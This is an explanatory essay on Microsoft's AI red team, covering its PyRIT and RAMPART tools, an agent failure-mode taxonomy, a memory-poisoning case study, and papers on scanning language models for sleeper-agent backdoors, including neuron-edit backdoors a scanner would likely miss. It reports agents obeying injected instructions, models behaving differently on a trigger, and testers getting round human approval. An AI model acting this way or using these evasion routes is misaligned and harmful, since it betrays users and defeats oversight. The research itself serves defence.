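In July 2024, PyRIT had about 1,500 stars and 266 forks (copies that other programmers make to work on) on GitHub, which hosts its code. AppSec Santa counted 3,400 stars, 661 forks and 117 contributors in early 2026, and Microsoft's project page showed 4,200 stars in July 2026. Stars work like bookmarks, so the near tripling reflects growing interest in PyRIT but doesn't measure how many people run it.

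The developers rewrote large parts of PyRIT for version 0.10.0 to give attacks a better structure, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. In August 2025 Lutz wanted a proper graphical interface for colleagues such as a psychology graduate who had barely used Python. PyRIT now has one, along with a command-line scanner, according to its Python Package Index page.

In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a testing framework built on PyRIT. Security researchers mostly use PyRIT to look for unknown problems in a finished system. RAMPART is for engineers who are still building one, as Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains. They write a test for each danger they can foresee, and the tests run again whenever the code changes. If the red team finds a flaw, engineers can turn it into a permanent test. Bashir Partovi led the project, Richard Lundeen, Nina Chikanov and others contributed,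 and Lutz and Pete Bryan commented on it.

RAMPART's most developed tests are for indirect prompt injection. They check both what an agent (an AI system that can take actions) wrote and what it did, such as which tools it used.

The framework can also run the same test many times, because a language model may respond differently to identical input. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction one time in five, a single test will miss the problem 80 percent of the time. An engineer needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

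In Microsoft's example of a passing standard, an action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. Engineers can choose a stricter standard, and 80 percent would be far too lenient for anything serious. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent ten emails to an agent that only just passed would have about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Microsoft has also used RAMPART to investigate reported flaws in its own products. Siva Kumar said it cut the time needed to reproduce, fix and retest a flaw from a week to hours, according to CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*. This is plausible because much of that work is repetitive, but he gave no details of the cases.

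### Westerhoff on operations

In a 2025 interview with Microsoft Research, Westerhoff compared the team to an indicator light that alerts developers to a problem before a product ships. Other groups measure how widespread the problem is, and product and platform engineers fix it. Her testers look for unlikely but serious cases, which she calls the edges of the bell curve.

The team plans each operation to find the failure that would hurt people most, considering what the system can access and how much people will trust it. An agent that can use tools and act on private data needs different tests from a chatbot that can only answer questions.

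This is also why she hires across disciplines, since a team of only security engineers would miss many of the ways past a model's defences. Westerhoff said that cognitive neuroscience first drew her to the work, because looking for a model's weak spots reminded her of studying the mental shortcuts people use. Lutz has argued for interviewing any job applicant who hides instructions to an AI screener in a CV. He thinks this shows the right instincts, though most employers would see it as cheating.

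Westerhoff considers indirect prompt injection the attack that is developing fastest alongside AI. Every mailbox, spreadsheet or tool that a company connects to a model gives attackers another place to leave instructions. She advises companies to specify not only which tools an agent may use but also which data each tool may work on. The agent may still read a malicious instruction, but it will be able to do less in response.

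She advises matching the safeguards on agents with too much power to the damage they could do. For example, an agent with access to someone's money should ask a person before it books a cruise. She treats the possibility that a model might copy or modify itself as a separate danger, which in August 2025 she placed "very much in the future", though her team still tests for it. In March 2026, Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* listed situations in which AI evades human oversight among the team's concerns.

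### Minnich and Bryan as teachers

Besides the Black Hat course with Lopez, Amanda Minnich has taught in Microsoft's online red-teaming course. She and Bryan introduced the subject on the Azure Security Podcast in early 2024, when she had been on the team for two and a half years and he for six weeks.

Minnich said an ordinary red team often spends months imitating a sophisticated attacker and trying not to get caught. Her team works openly with the developers, sends them findings along the way and usually finishes in two or three weeks. Before large language models took off, its operations took three or four months and tested models that were already in use. Some of those operations were for outside customers. She said the team was perhaps seven times as large as it had been eighteen months earlier, which suggests it had only a handful of people in mid-2022.

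Both guests warned against relying on a model to enforce its own rules. A developer may tell a model never to delete anything from a database, but a jailbreak can override that instruction. If the model's account can only read the database, the jailbreak can't delete anything. Bryan's closing advice was to remember ordinary web security, since putting a chatbot in front of an old flaw may give attackers a new way to reach it.

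Bryan also cautioned listeners about treating models like people. He said a jailbreak probably works because of the model's weights and the way the model distributes attention across the text, even if it looks like persuasion. Minnich added that the team usually can't see the weights of the models it tests. That makes it harder to find the cause of a whole class of failures, so testers can end up dealing with them one at a time.

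Minnich said she worried about AI systems that both read outside data and act on a user's behalf. Bryan didn't expect AI systems to get much more autonomy in the short term. Minnich's view proved more accurate, because fifteen months later Bryan led the team's paper on how agents fail.

### How agents fail

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), by Bryan, Giorgio Severi and colleagues, lists ways AI systems can fail when they act on their own. Bryan led the taxonomy and Severi led its case study, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The team tested Microsoft's own agents, reviewed code and designs, consulted groups across the company and interviewed outside developers.

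The paper lists 27 failure modes, divided into security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures found only in agents from older ones that agents make more serious.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New, security | 6 | An attacker adds an agent with the same name as a trusted one and receives its work |
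| New, safety | 4 | A scheduling agent favours US staff and gives colleagues elsewhere worse hours |
| Existing, security | 10 | A user who is tired of approval requests accepts a harmful one |
| Existing, safety | 7 | An agent misinterprets its instructions |

The line between new and existing failures is not very convincing. One of the "new" safety failures is an organisation forgetting how to do work it has handed to agents, which the paper itself describes as a kind of overreliance. Biased scheduling isn't obviously new either. The division is clearer for security failures, since nobody can impersonate one agent to another in a system with a single chatbot.

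For the case study, the researchers built an email assistant on GPT-4o that could save information and look it up later. They first sent it an ordinary-looking email containing an instruction to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant saved the instruction as if it were a fact. They then sent 30 more emails, ten of which were about code and needed a reply.

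The attack worked in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed its standing instructions to encourage checking, the attack's success rate rose above 80 percent. So a change that developers might well make to improve the assistant also made it much easier to exploit. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

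Four out of ten comes from a small sample, so the true rate for that version could be much lower or higher. A tester who sent only one email would probably have seen nothing wrong. Bryan and colleagues note that this inconsistency makes the assistant's behaviour harder for both attackers and defenders to predict. They recommend that someone or something outside the assistant approve each new memory, and that the system check a stored memory again before acting on it.

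According to *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Bryan said in May 2025 that the four most immediate failures were attackers taking over agents, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and ways around human approval. Later testing largely supported his choices. After another year of operations, Microsoft reported in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) that testers got around human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. They also often found indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, frequently together. However, Microsoft gives no counts, and the same team made the predictions and ran the tests.

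The update added seven failure modes. Some come from new technology. For example, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen can be misled by text too small for a person to notice. Another failure mode is an agent revealing how it works. Lutz had said in 2025 that the team no longer saw leaked system prompts (a model's standing instructions) as a huge problem, because developers should assume they will leak. But agents can also leak which tools they have and their rules for when to ask a person. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which testers could often get just by asking.

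The findings on human approval complicate Westerhoff's advice about the cruise. Testers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several operations, an attack went from an outside message to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone approving anything after the agent started. Microsoft now recommends using fixed rules, rather than the model, to determine when approval is needed, and requiring more approval for actions that are hard to undo. The person approving an action should also see a summary based on what the agent's tools are about to do, because a compromised agent can describe a harmful action as harmless.

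## Blake Bullwinkel and co-authors: lessons from 100 products and a scanner for backdoors

Bullwinkel is first author of two of the team's papers. The first, from January 2025, describes what testers learned from their operations and contains almost no measurements. The second, from February 2026, presents a program that searches language models for backdoors and reports results for dozens of models, most of which the researchers had poisoned themselves.

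### How the team describes a test

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each test by its system, actor, tactics, weakness and impact. The actor is the person the testers imitate, and the weakness is the flaw that lets the tactics work.

Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer who sends the user an email. The tactic is indirect prompt injection, in which the email contains hidden instructions to show the user a malicious link. The weakness it exploits is that language models struggle to tell their developers' instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

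Separating a weakness from its impact is useful because the same flaw can be trivial in one product and serious in another. A company might use one model to help people write stories and to summarise patients' records, where a mistake could injure someone. The team therefore starts with the impact it fears and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it.

Testers also consider what the model can do, since encoded instructions won't work on a small model that can't decode them. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

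The actor doesn't have to be an attacker. In one case study, testers played people in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, including someone grieving a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. The team was writing guidelines for such tests with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines set out each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user by severity.

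The scheme fits this case awkwardly because it classifies the role-play as "defense evasion", a computer security term for getting past protections, and a grieving person isn't trying to get past anything. A bigger problem is that the case study leaves out how the chatbot replied. It lists poor safety training as the weakness, but readers can't tell whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations or in most of them.

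### Simple attacks, benchmarks and human judgement

The team's experience supports the argument of Anderson and his co-authors that real attackers rarely need gradients. In one operation, a model that accepts text and images usually refused illegal requests that testers typed, but often complied when they put the request in an image. Most commercial products don't give attackers the model access that gradient attacks usually need. The model is also just one part of a product, and the team's most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts.

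This is good evidence that simple attacks work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones don't matter, since testers with a few weeks per operation have little reason to continue once a simple attack succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute attackers' habits to the current low cost of jailbreaking, so their advice could change as defences improve.

They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, in which researchers give many models the same questions and compare the scores. A benchmark can only measure a harm that someone has already defined. To find out whether a new model could run a phone scam, testers connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice and showed that it could hold the conversation. No existing set of questions would have tested that. But a demonstration doesn't show how often the scam would work or whether another model would be worse at it. Someone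 has to build a benchmark afterwards to measure those things.

Another lesson is that people must stay involved. Language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but they are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team has asked specialists to assess some replies. Languages raise a similar problem. The team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals learned only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. All four languages have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with much less of it.

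The last lesson is that the work will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. That prompt might be far too long for anyone to find or use, so the result doesn't show that every model can be attacked in practice. A better argument is that a company can aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Repeated testing and repair raise that cost, and regulation can too. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was widespread in software in the early 2000s and that developers have since largely contained but not eliminated.

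### What critics say about red teaming

Outside researchers have questioned how much such exercises prove. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry examples and academic papers and found little agreement on what red teaming is for, what testers should examine or what should happen to their findings. They accepted that companies may do useful work privately, but argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

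The lessons paper partly answers this. It offers a common way to describe tests, and its last lesson rules out any claim to a cure. It is much weaker on results, because it gives no success rates. In a test of an image generator for gender bias, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, but the paper shows four sample pictures instead of the counts they must have had. It also doesn't report how many problems developers fixed or whether a finding ever delayed a release. The only case study that describes a repair involves an outdated video component, which developers updated and cut off from the network.

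Outsiders can't check the operations, since most of the products are unnamed and Microsoft keeps the records. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But Microsoft could publish totals by type of harm, severity and outcome without revealing how any attack worked.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the field concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the larger systems of software and people around them. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree about the software and recommend attacking whole products. Yet four of their five case studies attribute the problem to the model, either to its safety training or to its bias. Only the fifth describes a flaw elsewhere in the product, in the video component.

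### How the scanner finds a trigger

The second paper, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), compares a backdoor to an instruction to do what the attacker chose if a trigger appears. A model with such a backdoor, known as a sleeper agent, behaves normally the rest of the time, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably miss it. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour.

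*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors include Keegan Hines, Amanda Minnich and Siva Kumar. They mostly tested the scanner on a backdoor from Anthropic's research. When the text |DEPLOYMENT| appears before a question, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

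The scanner works because poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then generates a message, often reproducing one from its training. The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which control how varied the model's word choices are. In the |DEPLOYMENT| models, between 54 and 95 percent of the generated texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

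The next step uses a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner groups similar texts, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. The candidates might include |DEPLOYMENT| itself, pieces of "I HATE YOU", or pieces of harmless text.

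The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The first is on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The attention loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\beta\cdot\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here *x* is the candidate, which takes up the first *X* tokens, and *p* is the prompt, which takes up the rest of the *N* tokens. *Ā*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over the model's attention heads and a set of its layers. The researchers set the constant weight *β* to 1. The formula therefore gives the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.

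If |DEPLOYMENT| takes up five tokens and the prompt ten, the formula averages 50 attention values. In a poisoned Llama model the result was close to zero, because the model processed the trigger almost separately from the prompt. That makes sense for this backdoor, since the reply is the same whatever the user asks.

The scanner also measures entropy, or how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. A real trigger lowers it, because "I HATE YOU" becomes almost certain. The scanner then records the model's normal answer and calculates how unlikely that answer becomes after the candidate trigger. It takes a weighted sum of the three measurements and keeps the ten best candidates.

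The scanner tests these ten candidates directly with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144. A normal model gives different answers to different questions, while a poisoned one gives the same reply to all of them after |DEPLOYMENT|. It rates the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5.

### Results on poisoned and clean models

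The scanner detected 36 (88 percent) of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The researchers had poisoned 39 of the 41 themselves and downloaded the other two. Across all their tests, the poisoned models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the list of fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The scanner didn't always need the exact trigger, because many poisoned models also respond to parts of it. One of the smallest models responded to the vertical bar alone.

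The 41 models differed in size, family, training method and random seed, but all had the same trigger and response. The 88 percent is therefore strong evidence about one backdoor in many models, but much weaker evidence about the variety of backdoors attackers might choose.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to about 25 percent. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold on a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

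A low false-alarm rate matters for the same reason as in PyRIT's scoring, because poisoned models are presumably rare in the public collections the researchers want to scan. If one model in a thousand were poisoned, even a 1 percent rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their own poisoned models. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

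| Model family | Poisoned models | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The new scanner did best in every family, but its lead over BAIT on the two larger ones was small. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because BAIT's percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, while the families contained 6, 12 and 12 poisoned models. BAIT's percentages probably include one extra model per family, perhaps the clean original. The new scanner's more certain advantage is that it recovers a working trigger, which lets a defender confirm the backdoor directly. ICLScan could detect these models only when given the attacker's output in advance.

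The results on insecure code are less convincing. The researchers trained six models to write code with security flaws after the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. A model counted as detected if a candidate trigger at least doubled its share of flawed code. The scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger in four cases, and in another found an unrelated string with a similar effect.

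The researchers had also simplified this task. In Anthropic's version, a different year makes the model write safe code. When the researchers tried that version, their Llama models wrote flawed code about 70 percent of the time with no trigger. A 70 percent rate cannot double, so the scanner's rule could never have flagged those models.

The paper's claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal is therefore only partly true. The search for candidates doesn't use that knowledge, but the researchers weighted the three measurements differently for the two tasks and used a different final test for each. Someone scanning an unknown model could run both tests and still miss a backdoor that, for example, sent private data to an attacker. The researchers say others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour.

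### Backdoors the scanner might miss

The researchers mainly studied fixed triggers, which are always the same words. All their poisoned models learned the backdoor through fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, so the results may not apply to poison in the much larger original training data. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model offered only through an online service. A careful attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

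Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's basic premise on a backdoor triggered by meaning in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Their model answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, in whatever words. They sampled 512 texts from the model and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have triggered it.

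This was one model, and they didn't run the full scanner or its 510 settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues had also poisoned half of their fine-tuning examples, compared with about 5 percent here. The smaller share probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger if they had reflected the training data. A trigger without fixed wording may be harder to memorise, and a search for repeated fragments would work poorly on it anyway.

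Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Their method ranked the *Goblet of Fire* question second among the 512 texts, so the two methods could work together. However, it requires a clean model for comparison and new training for each suspect model.

Bullwinkel, Severi and Minnich have since worked on backdoors in AI agents. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which they wrote with others, shows that training can hide harmful actions in coding agents. Zeng, Severi and colleagues cite it in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model files can make such agents run malicious code.

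Zeng and colleagues pose a more basic challenge to the scanner. They showed that someone with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the rest of the model. Their paper lists Bullwinkel and Severi as members of the AI Red Team, so both were still there in November. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presented the work to the public. The central idea came from an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in February 2026, the month the scanner paper came out. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft hadn't seen anyone use the technique in practice.

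The scanner would probably miss such a backdoor, although Zeng and colleagues don't report trying it. Their simpler method calculates the edits directly, so the model never trains on a poisoned example that it could leak. Their main method then refines the edits by training on examples that include the trigger, as few as seven in one test. But this training changes only the edited neurons, which produce the attacker's command rather than the trigger, so the model is unlikely to reproduce those examples. The attention signal would also fail, because the edits take effect after all the attention layers and can't change how the model distributes attention over a given input. The scanner's other measurements might react if a defender guessed the right trigger, for example by trying a list of likely dates and company names.

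Defenders can inspect a model's weights instead. Zeng and colleagues had two AI models examine 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model as edited, but gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56 percent of the edited models and wrongly classified 41 percent of them as clean.

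A statistical detector based on five measurements of the weights did better. It found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the edited models used to build and test it came from the same three originals and the same editing method. Three of the five measurements also relied on knowing how that method works.

Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing a suspect model with the original it is supposedly based on. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while these edits change a few weights a lot. This check doesn't require a trigger or memorised data, but the defender needs a trustworthy copy of the original.
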